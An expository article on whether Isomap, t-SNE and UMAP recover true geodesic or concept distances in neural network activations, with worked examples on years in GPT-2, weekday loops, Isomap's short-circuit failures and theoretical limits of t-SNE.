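# Whether Isomap, UMAP and t-SNE Recover the True Distances in Neural Network Activations

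## What it means to recover distances from activations

Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP are dimensionality reduction algorithms. They map points in a high-dimensional space to positions in a lower-dimensional one, usually with two or three dimensions, so that people can view them. Researchers who study neural networks run these algorithms on a network's activations and often interpret points that are close together in the result as similar and points that are far apart as different. This interpretation is valid only if the algorithm preserves distances, and there can be more than one kind of distance between the same points.

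A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A list of *n* activations is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes brain recordings the same way, with one axis for each neuron. If a researcher feeds a language model a hundred sentences, each about a different year, the activations at a given layer form a hundred points in a space that may have thousands of axes.

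Such points rarely fill the space. If the sentences differ only in the year, a single number accounts for most of the variation and the points lie near a curve. If two numbers varied, the points would lie near a surface. A *manifold* is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks flat when viewed closely enough, as the ground does to someone standing on the Earth. Real activations meet this definition only loosely. Chung and Abbott note that noise and sparse sampling usually leave a cloud of points, so in practice the manifold is a shape that researchers fit to the cloud. For instance, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues average the activations of all prompts that share an answer, such as "Wednesday", and pass a smooth curve through the averages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026).

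### Chord distance and geodesic distance

A straight 10 cm wire bent into a semicircle has ends about 6.4 cm apart in a straight line, but still 10 cm apart along the wire. The straight-line distance is the *chord distance*, and its path may leave the manifold (here, the wire). The *geodesic distance* is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. The two can differ far more on a sheet of paper. If an A4 sheet is rolled into a tube until its long edges almost touch, two facing points on those edges are a few millimetres apart by chord distance and 21 cm apart along the paper.

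To measure a path γ, mathematicians cut it into short pieces, add up the chords of the pieces, and take the least upper bound of these sums over all ways of cutting:

$$L(\gamma)=\sup\sum_i \lVert \gamma(t_i)-\gamma(t_{i-1})\rVert$$

Geodesic distance is thus a sum of very short chords. Geodesic and chord distances nearly agree over short stretches of a smooth manifold but differ over long ones. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) illustrates this with the "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled into a spiral. Points on neighbouring turns are close by chord but far apart along the sheet. Methods that work from chords alone fail to detect that the roll is two-dimensional.

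The difference matters in interpretability research, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal states, because two common kinds of claim depend on it. One is that a model represents two concepts as close together. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and found that the curve of internal states folds back on itself, so states for distant positions of the car can be close in chord distance. A reader who relied on chord distance would mistake those positions for near neighbours.

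The other kind of claim is that some path between two concepts is natural. Researchers *steer* a model by replacing or shifting its activations partway through the computation, usually moving them in a straight line. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the bend in the weekday curve, through activations that ordinary prompts may never produce. A route along the curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Each route is the shortest path under a different distance, so choosing a route means choosing a distance.

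A two-dimensional projection can hide bends in a curve. Engels and colleagues had plotted the activations for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a language model, in two dimensions, where both looked like circles. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) added a third dimension and found that both shapes also weave up and down.

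### From homeomorphism to isometry

A *homeomorphism* is a continuous map between shapes whose inverse is also continuous. It preserves the order of points along a curve, as well as loops, holes and the number of separate pieces, but not necessarily distances. For example, if you mark an elastic band every centimetre and then stretch one half, the marks stay in order but are no longer evenly spaced.

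A *Riemannian isometry* keeps the lengths of paths along the manifold. Examples include bending a wire without stretching it and rolling a sheet of paper. In *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, de Silva and Tenenbaum start from a map that preserves infinitesimal lengths and angles. The length of a path is the sum of its infinitesimal steps, so the map preserves the length of every path. It therefore preserves the geodesic distance between two points, which is the length of the shortest path between them. Chord distances may change, as they do in the semicircle and the tube.

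A *global isometry* leaves the distance between every pair of points unchanged. If distance means chord distance, the only changes allowed are sliding, turning and reflecting the whole object. Rolling up a flat sheet is not an isometry in this sense, but it is if distance is measured along the sheet. Two authors can therefore disagree about whether a map is "isometric" while agreeing on every measurement.

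Neural networks have no natural unit of length, so researchers usually settle for a *scaled isometry*, which multiplies all distances by the same constant, as a street plan does. A *conformal* map is weaker because it preserves angles but can scale distances by different amounts in different places. The Mercator map, for example, enlarges Greenland far more than Africa.

Some surfaces cannot be mapped isometrically to a flat plane, even if bending is allowed. De Silva and Tenenbaum give the example of a fishbowl, which cannot be flattened without stretching or tearing. If the activations for a concept lie on such a surface, any algorithm that maps them to two dimensions will distort some distances.

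Two manifolds can also match in the distances along their surfaces but have different shapes in the surrounding space. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) contrast a plane with a Swiss roll. All angles and distances along the two are identical, but they score as very dissimilar under Procrustes analysis, which rotates one cloud of points to fit another as closely as possible. Two surfaces can also nearly coincide in space while distances along them differ. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that the two kinds of comparison can disagree by an arbitrarily large amount. A finding that two networks or two layers have similar geometry therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the researcher compared distances along the surfaces or the surfaces' shapes in space.

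### Three questions that share the word isometry

When a paper reports that some representation is isometric to something else, it may be answering any of three questions.

1. The embedding question: do the coordinates that an algorithm assigns preserve distances along the activation manifold?
2. The concept question: does the activation manifold preserve distances between concept values, such as the number of years between 1950 and 1970?
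3. The output question: does the activation manifold preserve distances between the model's outputs, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word?

Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP directly address only the embedding question. Their input is a set of points, with no record of which year each point stands for or what the model would go on to write.

The three answers can differ, as they do for activations representing years. Modell and colleagues examined activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The order of the points along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99 by one measure and 0.97 by another, which supports a homeomorphism. But the spacing was uneven, with later years further apart than early ones. An algorithm that recovered the distances along this curve without error would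 therefore spread out the 1990s and squeeze together the years 1900 to 1909, and anyone who read calendar distance off its picture would be wrong. A picture with evenly spaced years would misrepresent the distances in the activations.

The output question can have a different answer from the other two. A probability distribution over the seven weekdays can vary in only a few independent directions, while the activation space has many more, so a model can in principle shift its activations a long way with little effect on its answer. Whether it does so has to be measured. For questions about months, Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the activation curve of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the matching curve of outputs, compared with 0.53 for straight-line distances between the same activations. An embedding algorithm cannot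 find such a relation from activations alone, because it also requires measurements of the outputs.

### Why curves are a special case

Many of the concepts in this literature are one-dimensional, such as years, ages, letters of the alphabet and, if closed loops are allowed, weekdays. For open curves, the claim of isometry alone is uninformative, because it holds for any curve of finite length that has two ends and does not cross itself, however much it bends. If we label each point with its distance along the curve from one end, two points labelled *s* and *t* are exactly |*s* − *t*| apart along the curve, which is also the distance between the numbers *s* and *t* on a ruler. Every such curve is therefore isometric to a straight interval of the same length when distance is measured along the curve.

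It follows that "the years are isometric to a line" would be true of any unbroken curve of years. The claim becomes informative once we choose a distance on the concept in advance, such as the number of calendar years between two dates. If the activations are in the right order, all that remains is to test whether they move the same distance along the curve for each calendar year. The concept and the activations are isometric up to scale, for that choice of distance, exactly when they do.

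In the GPT-2 case, the speed varied. Modell and colleagues got a much better match when they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019. If this scale were exact, the curve would cover 1/(2019 − *y*) units per year at year *y*. That is 1/20 in 1999 and 1/119 in 1900, so the curve would move almost six times as fast at the end of the century as at the start. One could not infer this from the order of the years or from the existence of an isometry to some interval.

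Similarly, a closed loop is isometric to a circle of equal circumference, so for weekdays the test is whether the seven gaps between neighbouring days are equal. But a surface can have curvature that no relabelling removes, like the fishbowl's. Doing well on years or letters therefore shows that an algorithm can measure length along a curve, but doesn't test it on the harder problem of a surface that can't be flattened without distortion.

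### Density-based and metric-based approaches

Isomap estimates the geodesic distance between far-apart points by adding up the short distances between neighbouring points along a path that connects them. It then computes coordinates whose straight-line distances match those estimates as closely as possible.

t-SNE, from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, turns the distances around each point into probabilities of picking each other point as a neighbour, and arranges the points on a plane so that similar probabilities arise there. It matches these probabilities rather than the distances themselves, and its cost function punishes separating close neighbours much more heavily than it punishes placing distant points side by side.

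UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) scales the distances around each point according to how far away that point's nearest neighbours are. It merges these local distances into one weighted graph, then searches for a layout whose graph is as similar as possible to the first.

Whether Isomap counts as a local or a global method depends on which distance one means. McInnes and colleagues group it with t-SNE, among methods that favour local distances over global ones, while de Silva and Tenenbaum call it global because it maps faraway points to faraway points. Both descriptions are fair, because Isomap tries to preserve long distances along the manifold (geodesics) but not long straight-line distances (chords).

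Isomap, UMAP and t-SNE all infer structure only from the positions of the activations. We call such methods *density-based*, even though Isomap never estimates a density. The term is broader than the "density geometry" of Wurgaft and colleagues, which is one specific rule that counts a step as shorter where activations are common and longer where they are rare.

Density-based methods still need some assumption about distance. Isomap's premise, as de Silva and Tenenbaum state it, is that the straight-line distance between neighbours is a reliable guide to the local geometry. UMAP instead assumes that the points would be evenly spread if distance were measured correctly, and it adjusts its unit of distance in each region to make them so. The choice of prompts therefore affects the geometry, because a region with many samples gets a smaller unit and the same gap counts as a larger distance there.

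In a *metric-based* approach, one states a distance and then looks for it in the activations. The distance may be between concepts. For days of the year, Modell and colleagues used the number of days the short way round the calendar, so that 31 December and 1 January are neighbours. The distance may also be between outputs, in which case one can use the model itself to carry it back into activation space (a *pullback metric*). The advantage of stating a distance is that it can be tested and found wrong, as calendar distance was for GPT-2's years. The disadvantage is that somebody has to propose it. Modell and colleagues concede that this does not scale, and that for a concept such as emotion a reasonable starting proposal may be hard to find. Density-based methods need no such proposal, which makes them attractive for exploring activations whose structure nobody knows yet.

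The two approaches share tools in practice. Modell and colleagues measured distance along their curve of years by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links, which is also how Isomap begins. They warn that such a graph can short-circuit, meaning that a false link joins two separate stretches of the curve, and that this can cause enormous errors in distance.

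## What Isomap recovers, in theory

Isomap estimates geodesic distances and then computes coordinates from them. The estimates and the coordinates have separate guarantees. The coordinates can distort the distances even when the estimates are almost perfect, because many shapes have geodesic distances that no arrangement of points in flat space can reproduce.

### The algorithm

The input is a list of points, such as activations, and a target dimension *d*, usually two or three. Isomap then takes three steps.

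1. It builds a neighbour graph by linking each point to every other point within a chosen radius ε, or to its *k* nearest neighbours. The length of a link is the chord distance between its two ends.
2. For every pair of points, it finds the route through the graph with the smallest total length. We call this length the *graph distance*.
3. It turns the table of graph distances into coordinates with classical multidimensional scaling (MDS).

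Neuroscientists use the same procedure on brain recordings. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each point is the activity of a whole population of neurons at one moment.

Classical MDS works backwards from distances to positions. Suppose the unknown positions are *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, with their average at the origin. The squared distance between two of them is

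$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert z_i\rVert^2+\lVert z_j\rVert^2-2\,z_i\cdot z_j$$

The last term contains the inner product of the two positions, and a full table of inner products determines the positions up to rotation and reflection. To isolate it, classical MDS *double-centres* the table of squared distances, which means subtracting the average of each row and each column and adding back the average of the whole table:

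$$b_{ij}=-\tfrac12\left(d_{ij}^2-\overline{d_{i\cdot}^2}-\overline{d_{\cdot j}^2}+\overline{d_{\cdot\cdot}^2}\right)$$

In matrix form this is *B* = −½*JD*⁽²⁾*J*, where *D*⁽²⁾ contains the squared distances and *J* is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/*n*. Classical MDS then finds the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of *B*. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every point, and Isomap keeps the *d* coordinates with the largest eigenvalues.

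*Rehabilitating Isomap* (Trosset and Büyükbaş, 2020) explains that a table of distances comes from points in flat space if and only if *B* has no negative eigenvalues, and that the number of positive ones is the number of dimensions required. If any eigenvalue is negative, no number of dimensions is enough, and classical MDS discards the negative part. Tenenbaum and colleagues described the result for curved shapes, such as a hemisphere, as a globally optimal representation. It is optimal for the inner products in *B*, but other coordinates may match the distances better.

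### How accurate the graph distances are

Bernstein, de Silva, Langford and Tenenbaum proved a guarantee for the first two steps in 2000. Trosset and Büyükbaş restate it in terms of four quantities:

- *r*₀, the minimum radius of curvature, is the radius of the tightest bend in any geodesic on the manifold.
- *s*₀, the minimum branch separation, is a chord distance below which two points are never more than π*r*₀ apart along the manifold. It is small if separate folds pass close to each other.
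- δ describes the sampling. Every location on the manifold must have a data point within geodesic distance δ.
- λ is the relative error that the researcher is willing to accept.

The theorem requires three conditions:

$$\varepsilon<s_0,\qquad \varepsilon<\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,r_0\sqrt{24\lambda},\qquad \delta<\tfrac{\lambda\varepsilon}{4}$$

If they hold, the graph distance between any two data points lies between (1 − λ) and (1 + λ) times the geodesic distance.

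These conditions limit two opposite errors. Links are straight chords, so they make distances along a curved manifold too short. For a stretch of length ℓ, the shortfall is at most a fraction ℓ²/(24*r*₀²), so halving the length of the links cuts this bound to a quarter. Paths through the graph must pass through data points, so they zigzag around the true geodesic and come out too long. Longer links reduce the zigzag. The linking radius must therefore be large compared with the gaps in the sample, but small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature and the distance between its folds.

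For an error of at most 10%, the radius can be almost as large as *r*₀, but δ must be less than a fortieth of the radius. On a circle, this takes about 130 evenly spaced points. Seven weekday averages are far fewer than that, but the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. If seven points lie evenly on a round circle and each is linked only to its two neighbours, every graph distance is 3.3% too short. The error is small and uniform because a path along a curve passes through each point in turn and cannot zigzag. Paths on a surface can zigzag, so surfaces need the denser sampling.

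More data improves the estimates. Trosset and Büyükbaş show that graph distances converge to geodesic distances for all pairs at once as the sample grows, if the radius shrinks at a suitable rate and the points are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every region of the manifold some probability. The sampling can be uneven. But they concede that dense sampling is rarely possible in practice, that a suitable radius is hard to choose, and that both problems get worse when the points lie off the manifold, as noisy activations do.

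Graph distances can converge even if the manifold is not convex, although many accounts of Isomap list convexity as a condition. Bernstein and colleagues did require a "geodesically convex" manifold, but they meant only that a shortest path joins any two points, which Trosset and Büyükbaş point out is true of every compact connected manifold. Graph distances therefore still converge on a sheet with a hole. Near a sharp corner of the hole, a link can cut across the gap and be up to 29% shorter than the path around it, but the absolute error is less than the length of the link and goes to zero as the links get shorter.

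### Short circuits

A single link between separate folds can ruin the estimates. For example, suppose a hundred points lie one unit apart along an open curve, which is bent into an almost complete circle so that its two ends are also one unit apart. With a neighborhood radius of 1.1 units, Isomap correctly links each point to the next, but it also links the first point to the last, which reduces the graph distance between those two from 99 to 1.

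The false link also shortens the route between every other pair of points more than 50 steps apart, so 1,225 of the 4,950 distances are wrong. The distances now match those between a hundred points around a closed loop, so Isomap draws a circle. If the points stood for the years of a century, the picture would suggest that the years repeat in a cycle, as weekdays do. The mapping is not even a homeomorphism, because the original curve has two ends and the circle has none.

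Balasubramanian and Schwartz argued in 2002 that errors of this kind make Isomap topologically unstable, and Gashler and Martinez (2012), citing them, describe the difficulty as long known. The theorem rules out short circuits by requiring the radius ε to be less than *s*₀. But the radius must also be greater than 4δ/λ, so a suitable radius exists only if the folds are far enough apart given the density of the sample. For an error of at most 10%, *s*₀ has to exceed 40δ; otherwise the theorem gives no such guarantee for any radius.

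Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, in *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance*, suggest using the smallest radius that connects the whole graph. This lowers the risk of short circuits. But on a surface it leaves few links to build paths from, so the paths zigzag more, and the radius may be well below the one the theorem requires.

Another option is to find and delete the false links. Cukierski and Foran (2008), in *Using Betweenness Centrality to Identify Manifold Shortcuts*, look for links that carry unusually many shortest paths, since the shortest paths between distant regions tend to pass through a shortcut. Gashler and Martinez's CycleCut algorithm removes all short circuits under conditions they specify. Neither approach could reliably repair the hundred-point curve, because all the links in its graph are equivalent by symmetry. To identify the false one, a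 researcher would need information from outside the graph, such as the year each point represents.

### When the coordinates are exact

If the graph distances are correct and the manifold is isometric to a convex region of *d*-dimensional flat space, classical MDS gives exact coordinates. A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. That segment is then the shortest path, so the geodesic distance equals the straight-line distance, from which classical MDS can recover the positions.

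The Swiss roll meets this condition because it unrolls into a solid rectangle, and open curves meet it because they are isometric to intervals. So for a concept such as the year, the final step of Isomap adds no distortion no matter how much the curve bends through activation space, and any error comes from the graph.

Graph distances always contain some error, so it also matters how much that error grows in the final step. Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2018), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, prove a bound for the convex case. Let *y*ᵢ be the true flat coordinates and *z*ᵢ the coordinates from Isomap. Let ξ bound the relative error of the graph distances, let ρ be the distance from the centre to the farthest point, and let ω be the standard deviation of the points in the direction where they vary least. If ξ is at most (ω/ρ)²/24, then

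$$\min_Q\left(\frac1n\sum_i\lVert z_i-Qy_i\rVert^2\right)^{1/2}\le\frac{36\sqrt d\,\rho^3}{\omega^2}\,\xi$$

where *Q* ranges over rotations and reflections. The bound on the typical error in position is thus proportional to ξ. It is much weaker for thin shapes, in which ω is small. For points that fill a square evenly, ξ can be at most 0.7%. For a strip ten times as long as it is wide, the limit is about fifty times stricter.

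The constants are too loose to serve as error bars. For the square, with ξ at its limit, the bound allows a typical error of one and a half times the side. But the bound does establish how the error falls with more data. If *n* points come from a uniform distribution on a *d*-dimensional manifold, and the radius is well chosen, the bound shrinks in proportion to (log *n*/*n*)^(1/*d*). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 4 times as many points in two dimensions, 256 times in eight, and about 33,000 times in fifteen.

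Arias-Castro and colleagues tested this rate on a cube that they bent along one axis, using between 100 and 1,000 points. The error fell as *n* to the power −0.50 in two dimensions, −0.14 in eight and −0.08 in fifteen. The predicted exponents were −0.50, −0.125 and −0.067. On a Swiss roll with uneven sampling, the error fell at about the two-dimensional rate. In theory, Isomap tolerates uneven sampling but needs a manifold with few dimensions.

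Even if Isomap recovers coordinates exactly, they may differ from the variable a researcher has in mind. Whiteley and colleagues study data in which the similarity between two items is a function of their hidden positions. If similarity depends only on the distance between the positions, and the positions fill a convex region, then geodesic distance along the data manifold is proportional to the distance between hidden positions. Isomap can then recover the positions up to scale, rotation, reflection and a shift. If similarity is instead a sum of separate functions, one for each hidden coordinate, Isomap recovers each coordinate only up to an increasing transformation. This preserves the order of the values but may stretch some ranges and squeeze others, as with the years in GPT-2.

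### Holes and curved surfaces

In 2003, Donoho and Grimes cut a rectangular strip out of the middle of a Swiss roll and ran Isomap on the rest. The surface still unrolls flat, but the hole means the flattened sheet is no longer convex. Isomap enlarged the hole and warped the sheet around it. Donoho and Grimes's own method, Hessian eigenmaps, requires only that each small patch be flat, and it reproduced the sheet almost perfectly.

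Trosset and Büyükbaş defend Isomap against this example. The shortest path along the sheet between two points on opposite sides of the hole has to go around it, so it is longer than the straight line across. An undistorted drawing of the sheet would show the hole correctly but understate this distance, so Isomap moves the points further apart. In their view, Donoho and Grimes wanted to recover the original flat coordinates, whereas Isomap represents geodesic distances in flat space as closely as it can.

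The defence is persuasive for anyone who wants distances rather than shapes, but the recovered distances are still not exact. The bound of Arias-Castro and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes a convex region. Trosset and Büyükbaş themselves would prefer to replace classical MDS in the third step with a method that minimises *stress*, the sum of squared differences between the distances in the picture and the graph distances.

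Curvature is a more basic obstacle than a hole. Two opposite points on the equator of a sphere are 180° apart, and each pole is 90° from both of them. In flat space, each pole would have to be the midpoint between the two equatorial points, so the poles would coincide, although they are 180° apart on the sphere. No flat space of any dimension can hold these four points at the right distances.

Gauss's *Theorema Egregium* (1827) implies that a surface in three dimensions can be flattened without distorting distances only if it bends in at most one direction at each point, as a Swiss roll does. Trosset and Büyükbaş conclude that Isomap can recover flat coordinates for nothing more complicated than a Swiss roll, but this is too narrow for activation spaces, which have many more dimensions. In four dimensions, for example, the surface (cos *u*, sin *u*, cos *v*, sin *v*) bends in both directions,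 yet a patch on which *u* and *v* each cover a quarter turn is isometric to a flat square. Isomap could recover the patch's coordinates exactly from correct geodesic distances.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Any small piece of a closed loop can be straightened without stretching, but no arrangement of points in flat space reproduces the geodesic distances around the whole loop. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a loop of length 7, and Isomap has estimated every geodesic distance without error. Each day is 1 unit from its two neighbours, 2 from the next pair and 3 from the remaining pair.

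Monday and Wednesday are 2 apart, and Tuesday is 1 from each, so in flat space Tuesday would lie halfway along the straight line from Monday to Wednesday. Wednesday would likewise lie halfway between Tuesday and Thursday, and so on, which would put all seven days on one straight line. Monday and Friday would then be 4 apart, but their distance in the table is 3.

Classical MDS approximates the distances. The squared distances in each row are 0, 1, 4, 9, 9, 4 and 1, which average 4. After double-centring, each day has an inner product of 2 with itself, and of 1.5, 0 and −2.5 with days one, two and three steps away. The resulting matrix has eigenvalues 8.375, 0.410 and −1.785, each occurring twice, and 0, occurring once.

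The two largest eigenvalues give a regular heptagon. Its distances are 1.34, 2.42 and 3.02, so adjacent days are 34% too far apart, while days on nearly opposite sides are less than 1% too far apart. If we keep all four coordinates with positive eigenvalues, the distances become less accurate:

| Days apart | Geodesic distance | Classical MDS, two dimensions | Classical MDS, four dimensions | Heptagon with least stress |
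|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.44 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.02 | 3.06 | 2.74 |

The negative eigenvalues explain this. The exact squared distances equal the contributions of the positive eigenvalues minus those of the negative ones. Classical MDS can only add contributions, so when it uses all the coordinates with positive eigenvalues, every distance is too long. The last column shows the regular heptagon that minimises stress, which spreads the error more evenly by making short distances too long and long distances too short.

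Adding points to the circle does not remove the problem. *Multidimensional Scaling* (2019) works out the solution for any number of evenly spaced points and shows that it converges to a solution for the entire circle. In the limit, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, −1/4, 1/9, −1/16 and so on, each appearing twice. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) notes this one-to-one pairing of positive and negative eigenvalues, and *Classical Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2022) proves that the signs alternate for spheres of higher dimension too.

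In two dimensions, the limiting picture of a circle is another circle with √2 times the radius. Trosset and Büyükbaş found this with 200 points on a loop of length 2. A round loop of that length has a radius of 0.32, and classical MDS produced one with a radius of about 0.45. In the limit, straight-line distances in the picture are 41% longer than distances along the original circle for close neighbours and 10% shorter for opposite points.

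But if we measure along the new circle, every arc is √2 times as long as the corresponding arc of the original. The factor is the same everywhere, so the map is a scaled Riemannian isometry. Distances in an ideal Isomap picture therefore have the right proportions only if we measure them around the ring, not straight across it.

The ring also does not show the shape of the original loop. Trosset and Büyükbaş compared the round loop with a 0.1 by 0.9 rectangle, which has the same perimeter. Evenly spaced points on the two loops have the same geodesic distances, so Isomap draws the same circle for both. Isomap would also remove the up-and-down weave that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral's weekdays. A round Isomap picture is therefore evidence that the days form an evenly spaced loop, but not that they lie on a circle in activation space.

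### What Nash's theorem adds

According to Verma's *Towards an Algorithmic Realization of Nash's Embedding Theorem*, John Nash proved in 1954 that every *n*-dimensional Riemannian manifold has an isometric embedding in a flat space of 2*n* + 1 dimensions. "Embedding" here means a placement of the whole manifold rather than coordinates for a sample of it. Any surface therefore fits in five dimensions, which might suggest that Isomap would succeed on a sphere if it used more dimensions.

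Adding dimensions would not let Isomap match every geodesic distance on a globe. Nash's theorem guarantees only a Riemannian isometry, which preserves the lengths of paths along the surface, and an ordinary globe in three dimensions already does that. Classical MDS is meant to make straight-line distances equal to geodesic distances, but a straight line through the globe from pole to pole is shorter than any route over the surface. Extra dimensions cannot remove this mismatch, or the one between Monday and Friday on a circle of weekdays.

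Nash's theorem also assumes the whole manifold is known, whereas a researcher has only a finite sample. Verma's *Distance Preserving Embeddings for General n-Dimensional Manifolds* presents two algorithms that adapt Nash's construction to samples, and proves that they approximately preserve all geodesic distances between points, even on curved manifolds. The number of dimensions they need depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension, volume and curvature, so it may be far more than the two or three that can be plotted. The distances they preserve are measured along the embedded manifold rather than straight across it.

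## What t-SNE and UMAP preserve, in theory

Unlike Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to make distances in the layout equal to distances along the manifold. Both first rescale the distances around each point, using a unit specific to that point, and convert them into similarities. They then search for a layout with matching similarities. The layout uses a single unit throughout, so this search does not reverse the rescaling.

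### The t-SNE algorithm

Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the data points, such as activations, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ their positions in the picture. t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on each point and uses it to compute the probability of picking each other point as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

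The bandwidth σᵢ is the width of the Gaussian at point *i*. The user chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, in bits, of a point's neighbour probabilities, so it equals *m* if *m* neighbours have equal probability and the rest have none. t-SNE adjusts each σᵢ until every point has the chosen perplexity, which makes the bandwidth smaller where points are denser.

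t-SNE then averages the two directions to get one similarity per pair, *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*ⱼ|ᵢ + *p*ᵢ|ⱼ)/2*n*. For the picture, it uses a different function:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This function has a *heavy tail*, meaning it falls off more slowly than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced it because a plane has much less room than a high-dimensional space for points at a moderate distance from a given point. The heavy tail lets t-SNE place such points further out.

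Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two points attract each other if *p*ᵢⱼ is greater than *q*ᵢⱼ and repel each other if it is smaller. The repulsion between distant points is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of their distance, so the loss constrains long distances only weakly.

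Even a perfect match between *P* and *Q* would distort distances, because the two functions have different shapes. Suppose every bandwidth is 1 and the two normalising sums are equal. Then *p*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢⱼ only if a data distance *d* becomes √(exp(*d*²/2) − 1) in the picture, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 would become 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4.

The bandwidths discard further information. Suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a perplexity of 2, t-SNE assigns them probabilities of 0.727, 0.236 and 0.036. Distances of 10, 20 and 30 give the same probabilities, because the bandwidth is also ten times as large. So do distances of 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, whose squares are 101, 104 and 109, each 100 more than the squares of 1, 2 and 3. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction. t-SNE therefore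 cannot distinguish a point whose neighbours are at very different distances from one whose neighbours are almost equally far away.

### When t-SNE separates clusters

The main positive theorems about t-SNE concern clusters. They analyse *early exaggeration*, a trick in which the software multiplies every *p*ᵢⱼ by a factor α during the first iterations to strengthen the attraction. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, show that the picture of each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast, until its diameter is at most

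$$c\,h\left(\alpha\sum_{j\ \text{in other clusters}}p_{ij}+\frac1n\right)$$

where *h* is the step size and *c* is a constant. If points have little similarity to other clusters, each cluster thus contracts to a tiny ball. The standard settings, with α = 12 and *h* = 200, meet the theorem's conditions for up to roughly 20,000 points. The theorem does not guarantee that the balls are separate, although Linderman and Steinerberger argue that two of them are extremely unlikely to land in the same place.

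Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) prove in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE separates clusters if the data meet two conditions. Squared distances within a cluster must be concentrated around one value, and squared distances between clusters must exceed that value by a factor that grows with log *n*. Then, with high probability, any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far apart in the t-SNE plot as either is from any point in another cluster.

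For Gaussian clusters in *d* dimensions, a separation between centres of order *d*^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, is enough for this. In 10,000 dimensions, such a cluster has a radius of about 100, but a separation of the order of 10 is enough. Arora and colleagues also show that t-SNE can pick out the tighter of two Gaussians with the same centre if their widths differ by a factor between 1.5 and 10.

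Neither theorem guarantees anything about distances between clusters, except that the clusters are separate. A picture can satisfy Arora and colleagues' definition whether the "Monday" and "Tuesday" clusters are 10 or 100 units apart, and even if Monday is next to Friday. The theorems also guarantee little about continuous shapes. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings on a straight line in three dimensions, and the random starting positions left it tangled. With a larger α and a smaller step, the early phase recovered the line. The same approach contracted a Swiss roll to a correctly ordered line, losing one of its two dimensions, though Linderman and Steinerberger expected the second phase of t-SNE to expand it again.

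They explain the improvement by showing that early exaggeration with these settings approximates *spectral clustering*, which groups points using eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) reports that Cai and Ma proved in 2022 that the two are asymptotically equivalent, and also described the distinct phases of the optimisation that follow. These results apply to specific versions of t-SNE. *EmbedOR* (2025), which proposes a related method based on curvature, cautions that the version in the theory it builds on differs from the popular implementations in scikit-learn and FIt-SNE.

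### What a t-SNE picture cannot reveal

The positive theorems show that clustered data produces a plot with clusters. Researchers usually want to infer the structure of the data from the plot instead, but Bergam and colleagues prove that this inference can fail badly.

They measure clustering with the *silhouette score*. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and 0 if there is no separation. They prove that for any dataset and any ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times the silhouette score and the same set of possible t-SNE outputs at every perplexity. A possible output here is any layout where the gradient of the loss is zero.

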